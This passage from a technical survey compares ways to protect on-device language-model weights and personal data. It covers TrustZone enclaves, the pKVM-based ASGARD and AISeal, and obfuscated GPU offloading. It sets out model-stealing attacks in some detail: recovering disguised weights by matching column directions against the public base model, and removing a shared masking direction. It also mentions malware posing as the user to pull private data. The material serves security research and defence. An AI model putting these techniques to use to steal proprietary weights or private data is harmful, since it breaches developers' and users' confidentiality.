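Both designs also leave side channels out of scope. TZ-LLM adds two, because the normal operating system can see how much memory each part of the model needs and how long each NPU job takes. This information may reveal the architecture but not the weights. Loading dummy data and running dummy jobs could hide the pattern, but would take extra time and energy.

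FlexServe encrypts prompts and answers between the app and the TEE, but malware that controls the operating system can still read them in an ordinary app. FlexServe also signs a record that links each answer to its prompt, so a remote service can verify that the approved software in the TEE produced the answer. The signed record doesn't help the user of a compromised phone, because the malware can change the text after the check or disable the check.

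### Who may install code in a phone's TEE

App developers usually can't publish an app that includes TZ-LLM or FlexServe. Trusty, Google's TEE system for Android, does not support trusted apps from third parties. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Trusty TEE*, a single party develops all the trusted apps and packages them with the system in one signed image, which the phone verifies when it starts. Trusted apps can use the device's secrets, and each new one enlarges the trusted computing base, so a phone maker has good reason to refuse a large inference program from a company it doesn't know.

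Some other TEE systems can accept trusted apps from outside companies, but the developer needs approval from whoever controls the phone's signing keys. In FlexServe's design, the device vendor signs the inference program. Both research teams used development boards, where they could change the firmware.

*Three-Body Problem* (Dong, Liu and Yu, 2024) examined 17 TEE systems for smartphones and more than 10,000 Android apps. The apps that used a TEE did so through functions that Android provides, most often for cryptography. An app can have the TEE use a key, for example, but can't give it a new program to run. Even if developers had permission to add programs, supporting many phone brands would be difficult. Most of the systems support a common programming standard, but some also have their own interfaces, and only nine of the 17 had enough public technical documentation to show how they work.

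NPUs are another obstacle. Wang and colleagues examined the open-source driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that they could extract a similarly small part, but someone would have to do this for each type of chip. FlexServe had to use a reverse-engineered interface to the board's NPU because the manufacturer's closed software can't load models layer by layer.

The most practical approach is probably for phone makers to install one inference program in the TEE and let developers supply encrypted models for it. Developers would then depend on the phone maker, as they did with Samsung's discontinued Knox service. Those who want to avoid this can consider protected virtual machines, or methods that disguise the weights and compute with them on a GPU in the normal world.

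## ASGARD and Android's AISeal: protection by virtual machine

Like TrustZone, a virtual machine can hide memory from Android on an Arm chip. It behaves like a separate computer, with its own operating system and memory, but shares the phone's processor with Android. A hypervisor, a small layer of software beneath both operating systems, keeps them apart. FlexServe used its own hypervisor to protect scattered pages of memory. Google's hypervisor, pKVM, is part of the Android Virtualization Framework, Android's set of components for running protected virtual machines.

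### How pKVM hides memory from Android

Arm processors have up to four privilege levels. Apps run at level 0 and Android's Linux kernel at level 1. The hypervisor runs at level 2, and the secure monitor that switches to TrustZone runs at level 3. According to Android's *AVF architecture*, the kernel starts at level 2 and then drops to level 1, leaving the pKVM hypervisor at level 2. From then on, pKVM treats the kernel as untrusted.

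With KVM, the ordinary Linux hypervisor, Android could read the memory of every virtual machine. Like FlexServe, pKVM prevents this with a second address table, which pKVM also uses to record who owns each page. Android owns nearly all the memory at first and gives some of it up to start a virtual machine. The table below traces a single page of memory.

| Step | Owner | Can Android read it? | Can the virtual machine read it? |
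|---|---|---|---|
| The phone starts | Android | Yes | No |
| Android gives the page to the virtual machine | Virtual machine | No | Yes |
| The virtual machine shares it to pass on an answer | Virtual machine | Yes | Yes |
| The virtual machine stops sharing it | Virtual machine | No | Yes |
| The virtual machine shuts down and pKVM wipes the page | Android | Yes, but the contents are gone | No |

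FlexServe turned its second table off when there was nothing to protect, but pKVM leaves Android's second table on. To limit the slowdown, pKVM keeps Android's addresses unchanged, so a single table entry can cover a large stretch of memory.

To stop malware from reading protected memory through another device, pKVM requires every device that can access RAM directly to have an IOMMU, hardware that checks the device's memory accesses. Malware could also use software in TrustZone to copy a protected page, so pKVM intercepts Android's calls to TrustZone and checks any request to share memory.

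Android still handles signals from the hardware and controls when the virtual machine runs. This keeps pKVM small, but a compromised Android can deny the virtual machine processor time or shut it down.

### Flexibility and trust compared with TrustZone

A virtual machine can run ordinary Linux with the chipmaker's existing NPU driver, which TrustZone's specialised operating systems can't do without changes. Like FlexServe, a virtual machine can also get more memory when needed.

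Android's *Security* page gives the size of pKVM's privileged part as roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million for the whole Linux kernel. Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* (August 2025) announced that pKVM had passed SESIP Level 5, a security certification for connected devices. According to Google, the evaluation included penetration testing for resistance to skilled, well-funded attackers who may have inside knowledge. The certificate is good evidence of the hypervisor's security, but a flaw in the software inside a virtual machine could still leak that machine's secrets.

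TrustZone also remains part of the trusted computing base. On Armv8-A chips, the generation before Armv9-A, privileged software in TrustZone can read all of the normal world's memory, including the hypervisor's. So although a protected virtual machine lets a large program run outside TrustZone, it can't protect that program from a compromised TrustZone.

### How ASGARD gives the NPU to a virtual machine

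pKVM protects the processor and memory, but a model also needs the NPU to run quickly. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extends pKVM so that a virtual machine can use the NPU directly while Android can't reach the model. The paper calls this secure passthrough.

When the phone starts, the hypervisor takes control of the IOMMUs and the NPU's reset switch before any attacker can interfere. Android then loads the virtual machine's software, which starts only if the device is genuine, its bootloader is locked, and the model's developer has signed the software.

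When it first runs, the virtual machine proves its identity to the developer's server through attestation and receives the model over an encrypted connection. Before shutting down, it encrypts the model with a key that only the same virtual machine can obtain again, and saves the encrypted copy in the phone's ordinary storage. It can later load that copy without contacting the server.

To run the model, the virtual machine requests the NPU from the hypervisor. The hypervisor gives it the NPU's control registers and sets the IOMMUs so that the NPU can reach the virtual machine's memory and no other device can. An app outside the virtual machine sends an input through shared memory and gets back the result, such as the label for a picture. ASGARD withholds the confidence scores, which makes training a surrogate model harder but doesn't prevent it.

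When the virtual machine releases the NPU, the hypervisor removes its access and resets the chip to clear any leftover data. Each handover takes less than 0.04 milliseconds, partly because Android's driver powers up the NPU once, when the phone starts. The virtual machine runs an unmodified copy of the same driver, which also tries to control the power. ASGARD gives that copy false addresses for the power controls, so its power commands have no effect.

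Android can take back the NPU or the memory at any time. The hypervisor wipes the memory before returning it, so malware that takes either one back can interrupt the model but not copy it.

### Leaving the virtual machine less often

When an NPU running a model reaches an operation it doesn't support, it signals the CPU to take over. Android receives the signal first and passes it on, so the processor has to leave the virtual machine and return. Delivering a signal this way took 3.7 times as long as delivering it to an unprotected driver.

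Moon and colleagues reduce the number of exits by reordering the model's operations. Suppose a model has two independent branches, each with an NPU step followed by a CPU step. Finishing one branch before starting the other gives the order NPU, CPU, NPU, CPU, with two handovers from the NPU to the CPU. ASGARD runs both NPU steps and then both CPU steps, which takes only one handover. The answer and the peak memory use stay the same.

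The team built ASGARD on Android 13 and Rockchip's RK3588S, an Armv8.2-A chip with an NPU. Each virtual machine had 512 MB of memory and one processor core. The tests covered two models that classify images, two that locate objects in images, and the two halves of a small text model.

| Model | Exits, usual order | Exits, new order | Added time, usual order | Added time, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
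| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | 1.39% | No change in order |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | 2.62% | No change in order |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

The protected SSD-MobileNetV1 ran slightly faster than the unprotected version, presumably because the unprotected version kept the usual order. Changing the order would probably speed up the unprotected version too.

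In a separate comparison that included handing over the NPU, protection added 2.01 percent to MobileNetV1's running time. ASGARD was 4.3 times as fast as a simulation of ShadowNet, which disguises weights so that an accelerator outside the TEE can use them. These times exclude the time taken by messages between Android and the virtual machine, so a real app would wait somewhat longer.

The results provide little evidence about large language models. The text model processed only 16 tokens, and its decoder generated one. Even the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B, at 1.93 GB, is almost four times as large as the virtual machine's 512 MB of memory. Android must also keep all of that memory in RAM while the virtual machine has access to the NPU, which is easy at this size but much harder with several gigabytes.

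The time overhead might be acceptable for a large model. The exits slowed the Lite Transformer decoder so much because a whole step took only a few milliseconds. A large model takes longer for each token, so the same number of exits would slow it by a smaller percentage. But most language models run their layers one after another, which leaves fewer independent branches to rearrange.

### What ASGARD adds to the trusted code

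Moon and colleagues count 12,000 lines of code in the original hypervisor. ASGARD adds about 2,000 for controlling the NPU's IOMMU and 200 for assigning and reclaiming the NPU. Including the kernel's power and clock management would have added another 13,000, so ASGARD leaves those jobs to Android. This is safe on this chip because the NPU and its IOMMU share a power supply, so if Android turns off the IOMMU to escape its checks, the NPU turns off too.

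ASGARD's developers reduced the software in its virtual machine from 28 MB to 17.4 MB. They started with Microdroid, Google's small version of Android for protected virtual machines, and switched off 471 of its kernel's 915 options, including networking and debugging. They also removed nearly all the standard utility programs and some of the barriers between programs and the kernel, since the only program running already has access to the model.

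That is still far larger than the TrustZone operating systems on two older phones, the Pixel XL (1.5 MB) and the Galaxy S7 (0.21 MB). TZ-LLM's NPU driver in TrustZone has only about 1,000 lines, whereas ASGARD's trusted code includes a Linux kernel and Rockchip's complete NPU software, part of which is closed source. But developers can use that software without rewriting it, and a flaw in it endangers the model in the virtual machine but not the payment keys in TrustZone.

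Because Android handles the NPU's signals, it could falsely report that a calculation has finished, and the virtual machine would then continue with incomplete data. If an attacker could set all the values in that data to 1 just before they were multiplied by the weights, the result would be the weights themselves. Moon and colleagues think that stealing a whole model this way would be difficult, because later layers discard some of the information. The hypervisor could check that each signal is genuine, but ASGARD doesn't do this yet.

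As with TZ-LLM, the timing of NPU jobs can reveal something about the model's architecture, and an owner who can read the memory chips directly can get the weights.

### What this offers older devices

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, part of Armv9-A, is a hardware extension for protected virtual machines. It encrypts their memory and separates them from TrustZone, which would remove two of ASGARD's weaknesses. But no available chip supported it when Moon and colleagues wrote their paper, and existing Armv8-A phones can't gain it through an update.

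ASGARD uses features that many of those phones already have and leaves the chipmaker's level 3 firmware and NPU driver unchanged, so a phone maker could add it in a software update. The chip needs a reliable way to reset the NPU and an IOMMU for every device with direct memory access, and the phone maker has to adapt the hypervisor to both.

The team examined what this would take on a Pixel 6, a 2021 phone, but did not do it. On that phone, only Trusty, Google's system in TrustZone, can reset the AI accelerator. The hypervisor would need extra code to request each reset from Trusty, and switching to TrustZone would take time.

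An older phone benefits only if its manufacturer still provides updates. An enthusiast could unlock the bootloader and install a modified hypervisor, but ASGARD's virtual machine does not start on an unlocked phone because it cannot verify whether the new hypervisor protects the model or copies it.

### AISeal: a protected place for personal data

Google is using the same hypervisor to protect the user. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, published on 7 October by Ang and Jiang (2026) of Google, introduced Android on-device AI seal, or AISeal, which is meant to keep personal data safe even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system.

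Such attacks are realistic. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) describes how an ordinary app can gain full control of recent flagship phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo through flaws in the manufacturers' own code. One demonstration used a Galaxy S26 Ultra with a locked bootloader. An attacker with that much control would still need to get past the hypervisor to read a protected virtual machine's memory.

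AISeal puts a database, a model and AI agents into one shared virtual machine. The database holds personal information, such as an index that connects the user's emails, messages and calendar. The model can process this information, and the agents can use both the database and the model to carry out tasks. To summarize the user's day, for example, an agent would look up the appointments and have the model write the summary inside the virtual machine. Only the finished summary should reach Android.

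Sharing one virtual machine saves memory and battery power, because each additional one would need its own operating system. But the hypervisor then separates only AISeal from Android. Access controls inside the virtual machine must separate the database from the agents, and a serious flaw in those controls could let one agent read everything.

The database is the most developed part of AISeal. The reference implementation currently uses AppSearch, Android's library for storing and searching data on the device, and phone makers can substitute their own database. Model inference will come through a future integration with AICore. Google's *About Android AICore* describes AICore as the system service that runs the Gemini Nano model on phones with Android 14 or later. Until that integration exists, an agent can't do the whole calendar task inside AISeal with AICore's model.

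It is unclear which phones support AISeal. Phone makers have a reference implementation to build on, but that doesn't mean any phone on sale uses it. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, lists seven phones that support Gemini Nano 4: the four Pixel 11 models and Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip 8, Z Fold 8 and Z Fold 8 Ultra. These seem likely candidates, but running Gemini Nano 4 doesn't require AISeal. Having pKVM isn't enough to support AISeal either, because AISeal needs its own software on top of pKVM.

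AISeal can't hide the answers from malware that controls Android, and the original emails and messages are probably still in their apps' ordinary storage. AISeal mainly protects the combined index, which could reveal much more than any one answer.

Malware could also pose as the user and ask the assistant for private information. Android normally allows only approved system apps to contact a protected virtual machine, but according to Android, this restriction fails once an attacker controls the operating system. AISeal therefore needs its own checks on which requests to answer and how much to release. Ang and Jiang promise strict outbound controls, and much of the protection will depend on how well these distinguish a user's question from an attacker's.

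### Whether one virtual machine could protect both secrets

| | ASGARD | AISeal |
|---|---|---|
| What it hides | The developer's weights | The user's personal data |
| From whom | The phone's owner, or malware that controls Android | Malware that controls Android |
| What should leave the virtual machine | The result, without confidence scores | The final answer |
| Inference inside the virtual machine | Yes, on the NPU | Planned |
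| Evidence so far | Measurements of a prototype with six small models | Google's description of the design |

The same hypervisor could protect either the developer's secrets or the user's, because it keeps Android out of the virtual machine in both cases. ASGARD's passthrough could let AISeal's models use the NPU. Android's own framework is moving in this direction, since its *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* includes a way to assign hardware devices to protected virtual machines.

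A system combining ASGARD and AISeal would need both an encrypted model and a private database. ASGARD gets its input from an ordinary app, where malware can read it. AISeal's planned inference would keep the user's data inside the virtual machine but would not necessarily hide the weights. If Android stored the model file unencrypted, the device's owner could copy it.

It would also bring together a developer and a user who have reason to distrust each other. The developer's program could read the user's messages and hide some of them in its answers, and the user can't easily inspect a program designed to keep secrets from them. The safest arrangement would give that program no network access and let separate, publicly inspectable code control what leaves the virtual machine. AndroidGuys' *Google details security and privacy framework for Gemini Intelligence on Android* reports that key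 parts of Google's AI security architecture are open source and that outside experts audit them.

The developer's model is also harder to protect than a user's data. The attacker may own the phone and needs to succeed only once to steal the model, whereas breaking into one phone's AISeal would expose one person's data. A hypervisor that protects users well may still be too weak to protect a very valuable model.

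### Who decides what runs inside

In ASGARD's design, the developer signs the virtual machine's software. But under Android's current rules, the bootloader accepts only virtual machine images signed by Google or the device maker, and an app can't supply its own kernel. Only apps signed with the phone's platform key can request permission to create or use a protected virtual machine. An independent developer therefore can't simply publish ASGARD in an app store.

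The shared inference program suggested for TrustZone could run in an approved virtual machine instead, but the developer would have to trust the program with the model's weights, and the user would have to trust it with private data. The owner's main power is to refuse the arrangement by unlocking the bootloader. Unlocking erases the user's data and makes the virtual machine's private data unusable. A developer's server can also detect the unlocked state through attestation and withhold the model.

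## Disguising weights so that an untrusted GPU can use them

TZ-LLM and ASGARD protect the NPU with a TEE or a hypervisor, which requires firmware changes that an app developer can't make. On many computers, the GPU stays in the normal world, where the owner can read its memory. With obfuscated offloading, the TEE disguises the weights, the untrusted GPU multiplies with the disguised version, and the TEE corrects the result.

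### Why designers split the work

In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how much running a model entirely inside a TEE slows it down. They used a desktop computer with Intel's SGX, a TEE that isolates a single program. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, took 23.3 seconds to process one input entirely in the TEE. It took 4.3 seconds when the TEE passed the matrix multiplications to an ordinary graphics card without disguising the weights.

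Multiplying by the weights makes up about two thirds of a language model's arithmetic. Another quarter is attention, which multiplies the tokens' intermediate results with one another. The remaining operations, such as normalization, account for less than 8 percent, so the TEE can run those and leave the rest to the GPU.

The 4.3-second system was Slalom, the first of this kind, which doesn't hide the weights. Splitting the work also adds delay, because data has to travel between the TEE and the GPU at every layer. According to *Amulet* (2025), Slalom takes 14 times as long as an unprotected program to run the image model ResNet-18.

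### A layer with four weights

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Each output has its own column of weights, (2, 0) for the first and (1, 3) for the second. With the inputs 1 and 2, the outputs are 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. The TEE can get these outputs from the GPU without sending it the original columns.

| Step | Who does it | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|---|
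| Start with the original weights | TEE | (2, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Multiply the columns by 3 and 2 | TEE | (6, 0) | (2, 6) |
| Swap the columns | TEE | (2, 6) | (6, 0) |
| Multiply by the inputs 1 and 2 | GPU | 14 | 6 |
| Swap the results back | TEE | 6 | 14 |
| Divide by 3 and 2 | TEE | 2 | 7 |

The first three steps happen once, before the model runs. The TEE repeats the last two for every token, so they have to require little computation.

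A safer disguise would add a random number to each weight. If the TEE adds (4, 2) to the first column and (−1, 5) to the second, the GPU gets (6, 2) and (0, 8) and returns 10 and 16. The TEE must then subtract what the random numbers contributed, which is 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 and 1 × (−1) + 2 × 5 = 9. That gives 2 and 7 again, but the correction takes four multiplications, as many as the original layer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, call this mask secure but self-defeating, because the TEE could have done the original calculation itself with the same number of multiplications.

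The TEE has to disguise the inputs too, since an owner who saw enough of a layer's true inputs and outputs could solve for the weights. For inputs, a fully random mask is practical. The TEE adds random numbers to the input, then subtracts the product of those numbers and the weights from the result. It can calculate this product before the input arrives. But it should use each set of random numbers only once, and producing new ones takes time.

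Some systems therefore build all their noise from a fixed set that they calculate in advance. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) identifies reusing this set as a weakness. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights in about six minutes. They also bypassed the checks that the systems Soter and TSQP use to detect false results from the GPU.

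### Four cheap disguises

Zhou and colleagues examined seven published schemes and found that, between them, they use only four ways of changing the weights. The table shows how much computation it takes to undo each one for a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the size used in the small language model BERT-Base. Multiplying by the layer's full weight matrix takes 589,824 multiplications per token. The times are for 768 tokens.

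| Disguise | Change to the weights | Arithmetic to undo it, per token | Measured time | Schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask, S | Adds secret numbers to a few weights | One multiplication per changed weight, or about 5,900 if 1 percent changed | 7.4 ms | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
| Low-rank mask, L | Adds the product of two thin matrices | 1,536 multiplications at rank 1, twice that at rank 2 | 3.1 ms at rank 1, 5.9 ms at rank 2 | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
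| Column scaling, D | Multiplies each column by a secret number | 768 divisions | 0.9 ms | TSQP, Soter, ArrowCloak |
| Column permutation, P | Shuffles the columns | None, only copying | 4.1 ms | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak |

The multiplication took the GPU only about a quarter of a millisecond, so the speed of such a system depends mostly on the corrections.

*LoRO* proposes a low-rank mask to fix statistical weaknesses in earlier schemes. The mask has the same form as a LoRA adapter. It changes every weight in the matrix, but the TEE can multiply the input by one thin matrix and then the other, which takes much less computation than multiplying by the full mask.

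TSQP, which is for quantized models, gives the GPU the integers and keeps the secret scales in the TEE. It also trains the model to differ more from the public model it came from. TransLinkGuard shuffles neighbouring layers differently, so the TEE must rearrange each layer's output into the next layer's order.

### What the public base model gives away

Most developers fine-tune a public language model rather than train one from scratch, and an attacker can download the same public model. *GroupCover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) raised the first serious doubts about disguises that take little computation. It reported that existing schemes had too little randomness and that an attacker could recover about 97 percent of the secret model.

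Their replacement mixes whole groups of columns, so that each disguised column contains parts of many originals. They report 19 percent overhead compared with an unprotected model. Wang and colleagues object that the TEE must do real matrix multiplication to undo the mixing. By their formula, the TEE would still do a quarter of the original work for a layer divided into four groups.

Neither Wang's team nor Zhou's tried to break GroupCover, but Zhou's team points to a possible weakness. GroupCover groups columns by how close they are to one another. Fine-tuned columns stay close to the public ones, so an attacker might guess the groups from the public model.

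ArrowMatch, an attack developed by Wang and colleagues, works because scaling and shuffling the columns of a weight matrix don't change their directions. If each column is pictured as an arrow, scaling changes only its length, and shuffling changes only its place in the matrix.

In the example above, suppose the public model's columns are (1.9, 0.1) and (1.1, 2.9). The disguised columns are (2, 6) and (6, 0). The first points nearly the same way as (1.1, 2.9) and the second nearly the same way as (1.9, 0.1), so anyone with the public model can tell how the TEE shuffled the columns.

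With hundreds of dimensions, the match is far clearer. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine distance between columns, which is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. A fine-tuned column was on average only 0.0006 from its public original, while the next-closest public column was 0.80 away. Fine-tuning barely changes the directions because the new model depends on most of what the public one has learned.

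Once the attacker has put the columns back in order, only their lengths are uncertain, and the public model gives good estimates of those. Brief training on less than 1 percent of the usual data corrects the remaining errors. On CIFAR-100, a test with 100 image categories, a surrogate of a model protected by TransLinkGuard scored 89.9 percent. An attacker with the unprotected weights would have scored 92.8 percent, and one with only the public model and the same small amount of data would have scored 44.1 percent. The other four schemes tested, including TSQP with its special training, protected their models little better.

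The attack depends on having the right public model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the low-overhead schemes may still protect models trained from scratch, but few of the models that small developers ship are trained that way.

### ArrowCloak and its shared direction

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak, which changes the columns' directions too. It chooses a secret arrow for each layer, adds a different multiple of it to each column, and then shuffles the columns. The correction takes little computation because the TEE multiplies the input by the secret arrow only once and reuses the result for all the columns.

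GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, compared with 4.3 seconds with Slalom and 23.3 seconds when everything ran in the TEE. Averaged over three models, ArrowCloak took 46 percent longer than Slalom. Correcting the results took up 41 percent of the running time, and the GPU's calculations only 16 percent.

The defence worked well against ArrowMatch. The surrogates' average accuracy fell to 60 percent, compared with 87 percent under the best earlier scheme for each task. The 60 percent figure was only about a tenth better than an attacker could do without the disguised weights.

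Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. The problem is to find the secret numbers in a set of equations whose results contain small random errors. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this argument runs in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues needed to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve learning with errors. They showed only that ArrowCloak's equation can be written in a similar form, which can also be true of an easy equation.

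Learning with errors also requires random equations and independent errors, but in ArrowCloak both come from the same fine-tuned weights. Wang and colleagues had checked that the differences between the public and private weights follow a bell curve, as the errors should. These differences followed one in all 73 protected layers of BERT-Base, but Liu and colleagues still recovered the order of every column.

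The attack is possible because all the added arrows lie along one line. An attacker can't find that line from a single column, but can find it from hundreds of columns stretched along it. The attacker can then ignore that direction and compare the columns in the other 767, where ArrowCloak has changed only their lengths and order.

Across six combinations of model and task, Liu and colleagues returned at least 99.92 percent of the columns to their original positions. In the three classification tests, the rebuilt models were within 1.6 percentage points of the original models' accuracy. For BERT-Base, the attack took 11.5 seconds and needed neither training data nor any queries to the protected model.

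An obvious fix is to use more than one secret arrow. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-Base with SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

| Secret arrows per layer | Columns put back in order | Answers that match the original's | TEE's correction work, as a share of the full multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
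| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

With only two possible answers, 48 percent agreement is about what guessing would give, so 512 arrows do protect the model against this attack. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU, which was also the problem with the fully random mask. The table shows the range between the two extremes. When the TEE did half the original work, the stolen model still agreed with the original on three out of four reviews.

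### Why stacking the disguises doesn't help

A designer might hope to get a strong scheme by combining many cheap disguises. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved that every efficient combination of the four, in any order, can be written as

(W + S + L)DP

where W is the original matrix. Stacking more disguises never produces more than one sparse mask, one low-rank mask, one scaling and one shuffle.

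The proof reduces a long chain of disguises to one scaling, D, followed by one shuffle, P. Consecutive scalings combine into a single scaling, and consecutive shuffles into a single shuffle. Shuffling and then scaling gives the same result as scaling with the factors in a different order and then shuffling, so all the scalings can be moved ahead of the shuffles and merged.

The masks also merge. Scaling or shuffling columns keeps a sparse mask sparse and doesn't change the rank of a low-rank mask. The sum of two sparse masks has at most as many changed entries as the two masks have in total, and the rank of a sum of low-rank masks is at most the sum of their ranks. The chain therefore reduces to WDP plus one sparse mask and one low-rank mask. Undoing D and P on these two masks moves them inside the bracket with W, and they remain sparse and low-rank. If so many masks are added that they stop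 being sparse or low-rank, the formula no longer applies and the saving in work is also lost.

This form shows what the four disguises leave exposed. P and D never combine columns, so each disguised column still comes from a single original. S alters only a few of a column's hundreds of entries, which usually changes its direction very little. L can change a column by any amount, but only within a few dimensions. In a layer of width 768, a mask of rank 2 leaves each column unchanged in 766 dimensions, which is enough for an attacker with the public model to recognize the columns.

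Changing the secret numbers regularly makes the weights easier to recover. Several schemes do so to keep an attacker from collecting many observations of the same disguise. But the weights stay the same, so each change gives the attacker another view of them, and comparing the views helps to separate the masks from the weights. Collapse, an attack by Zhou and colleagues, does this with at least four views. Keeping the secret numbers fixed doesn't protect ArrowCloak either, because the attack by Liu and colleagues needs only one view.

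Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the surrogate's accuracy is no more than five percentage points below the original's. They tested ViT-Base on images and the other models on three language tasks, for which the table gives averages. The last two rows show what an attacker could achieve with the unprotected weights and without any weights. In every row the attacker could use at most 1 percent of the original training data.

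| Protection | ViT-Base | BERT-Base | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter (S) | 90.3% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| LoRO (L) | 90.4% | 89.5% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| TSQP (D) | 89.4% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.4% |
| TransLinkGuard (P) | 90.3% | 89.6% | 89.3% | 93.0% |
| ArrowCloak (L, D, P) | 89.8% | 88.9% | 89.7% | 92.5% |
| All four disguises | 90.6% | 89.0% | 88.5% | 92.1% |
| Unprotected weights | 90.4% | 89.4% | 90.2% | 93.9% |
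| Public model only | 68.4% | 55.8% | 59.9% | 69.8% |

No surrogate scored more than three points below the result for unprotected weights in any test. Using all four disguises gave the models barely more protection than using one.

Zhou and colleagues ran each test only once, on models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and all the tasks were classification rather than writing text. They also tested only each scheme's change to the weights, without extras such as TSQP's special training. But ArrowMatch had already succeeded against TSQP with that training, and the geometric argument doesn't depend on the model being small. A developer who fine-tunes a public model shouldn't rely on any of these schemes to keep the fine-tuned version secret.

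### Mixing columns in pairs

The disguises that need little computation don't combine columns, so the columns remain recognizable. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a disguise that pairs up the columns and replaces each with a different blend of the two. With the columns (2, 0) and (1, 3), the first blend might be their sum, (3, 3), and the second might be twice the first column plus three times the second, (7, 9). Neither blend points in the same direction as either original column.

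For the inputs 1 and 2, the GPU returns 9 and 25. The TEE calculates the first output as 3 × 9 − 25 = 2 and the second as 25 − 2 × 9 = 7. Each correction uses only two numbers, however large the matrix is, whereas GroupCover's larger groups need far more work.

The extended defence also mixes the rows in this way and keeps the sparse and low-rank masks. Against Collapse, it reduced the surrogates' average accuracy across nine combinations of model and task to 62.2 percent, compared with 62.4 percent for an attacker with only the public model.

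Individual results varied around the average. On SST-2, the surrogate of Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 66.9 percent, almost 16 points more than the attacker could get from the public model alone. For ViT-Base, the attacker would have got a better model by ignoring the disguised weights. The Qwen result may be due to chance, or it may be a sign that some information still leaks, and single runs are not enough to tell which.

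The new defence takes about as long to run as ArrowCloak. For a 768-token input, one of BERT-Base's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds, against 923 with ArrowCloak. GPU computation took only 5 of the 903 milliseconds, and disguising, transferring and correcting data took the rest. At that rate, the whole model would take about 11 seconds. The prototype runs Python inside the TEE, so better code could probably reduce this time a good deal.

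Zhou and colleagues say that they tested the defence only against the existing version of Collapse, which nobody has adapted to mixed columns, and that they have no proof of security. ArrowCloak looked just as strong when ArrowMatch was the only attack it had faced, and it was broken about a year later. Mixing two columns makes the attacker's matching problem harder, but the public model still contains close copies of both.

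In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe existing schemes as either secure but slow, because of constant exchanges with the TEE, or fast but insecure. They propose another framework aimed at a better compromise.

### Hiding only selected parts

A developer can put some of the weights in the TEE and leave the rest readable, instead of disguising them all. In early designs, developers chose which weights to protect after training, on the assumption that the less important ones could safely stay outside. Research on TEESlice, a later design, showed that the early designs were vulnerable.

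Soter keeps 20 percent of the weights in the TEE and disguises the rest, but ArrowMatch still produced a surrogate with 87.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, five points below a copy of the unprotected model. NNSplitter hides the true values of only about 0.002 percent of the weights. With either scheme, an attacker can fill in the missing weights from the public model and repair the result with a little training.

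*TEESlice* (2024) assumes that attackers have the public model, and it separates public from private weights before the private training begins. The public model runs on the GPU unchanged, and training puts everything new into small additional parts that run inside the TEE. The owner can read all the weights on the GPU, but these are already public, so comparing them with the public model reveals nothing.

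That is sounder than disguising the weights, provided the small parts can learn the task well enough. It requires extra training, so a developer can't simply apply it to a finished model. The TEE still has to mask the data it exchanges with the GPU, which again creates a risk of reusing noise.

TensorShield, another selective design, keeps the weights it classifies as critical in the TEE, so its security depends on that classification. If the weights left readable outside the TEE came from private training, they contain some of what the model learned, and a new attack may extract more from them than the designers' tests did. TEESlice avoids this risk by keeping everything private inside the TEE. Developers who fine-tune with LoRA get a similar separation without extra effort because the adapter is already separate from the public weights. AegisGuard and LoREnc build on this.

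## AegisGuard and LoREnc: protecting fine-tuned adapters

When a developer fine-tunes a public model with LoRA, the adapter contains everything the developer added, so a thief needs to steal only that file, which is perhaps a few dozen megabytes. The small size also helps the defender, because a TEE can run an adapter much more easily than a whole model. *CoreGuard* (2024) reports that running an entire model in a CPU-based TEE slows it down by about 50 times.

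An adapter trained on a phone may also contain traces of the phone owner's messages, in which case the owner is the person who needs protection.

### Shielding only some of the adapters

The GPU can multiply the input by the public weights while the TEE handles the adapter. With the rank-8 adapter described earlier, the TEE does less than 1 percent of the arithmetic. The delay comes from the exchanges between the GPU and the TEE. The model in the iPhone experiment has adapters in 36 blocks, so it would need at least 36 exchanges for every token.

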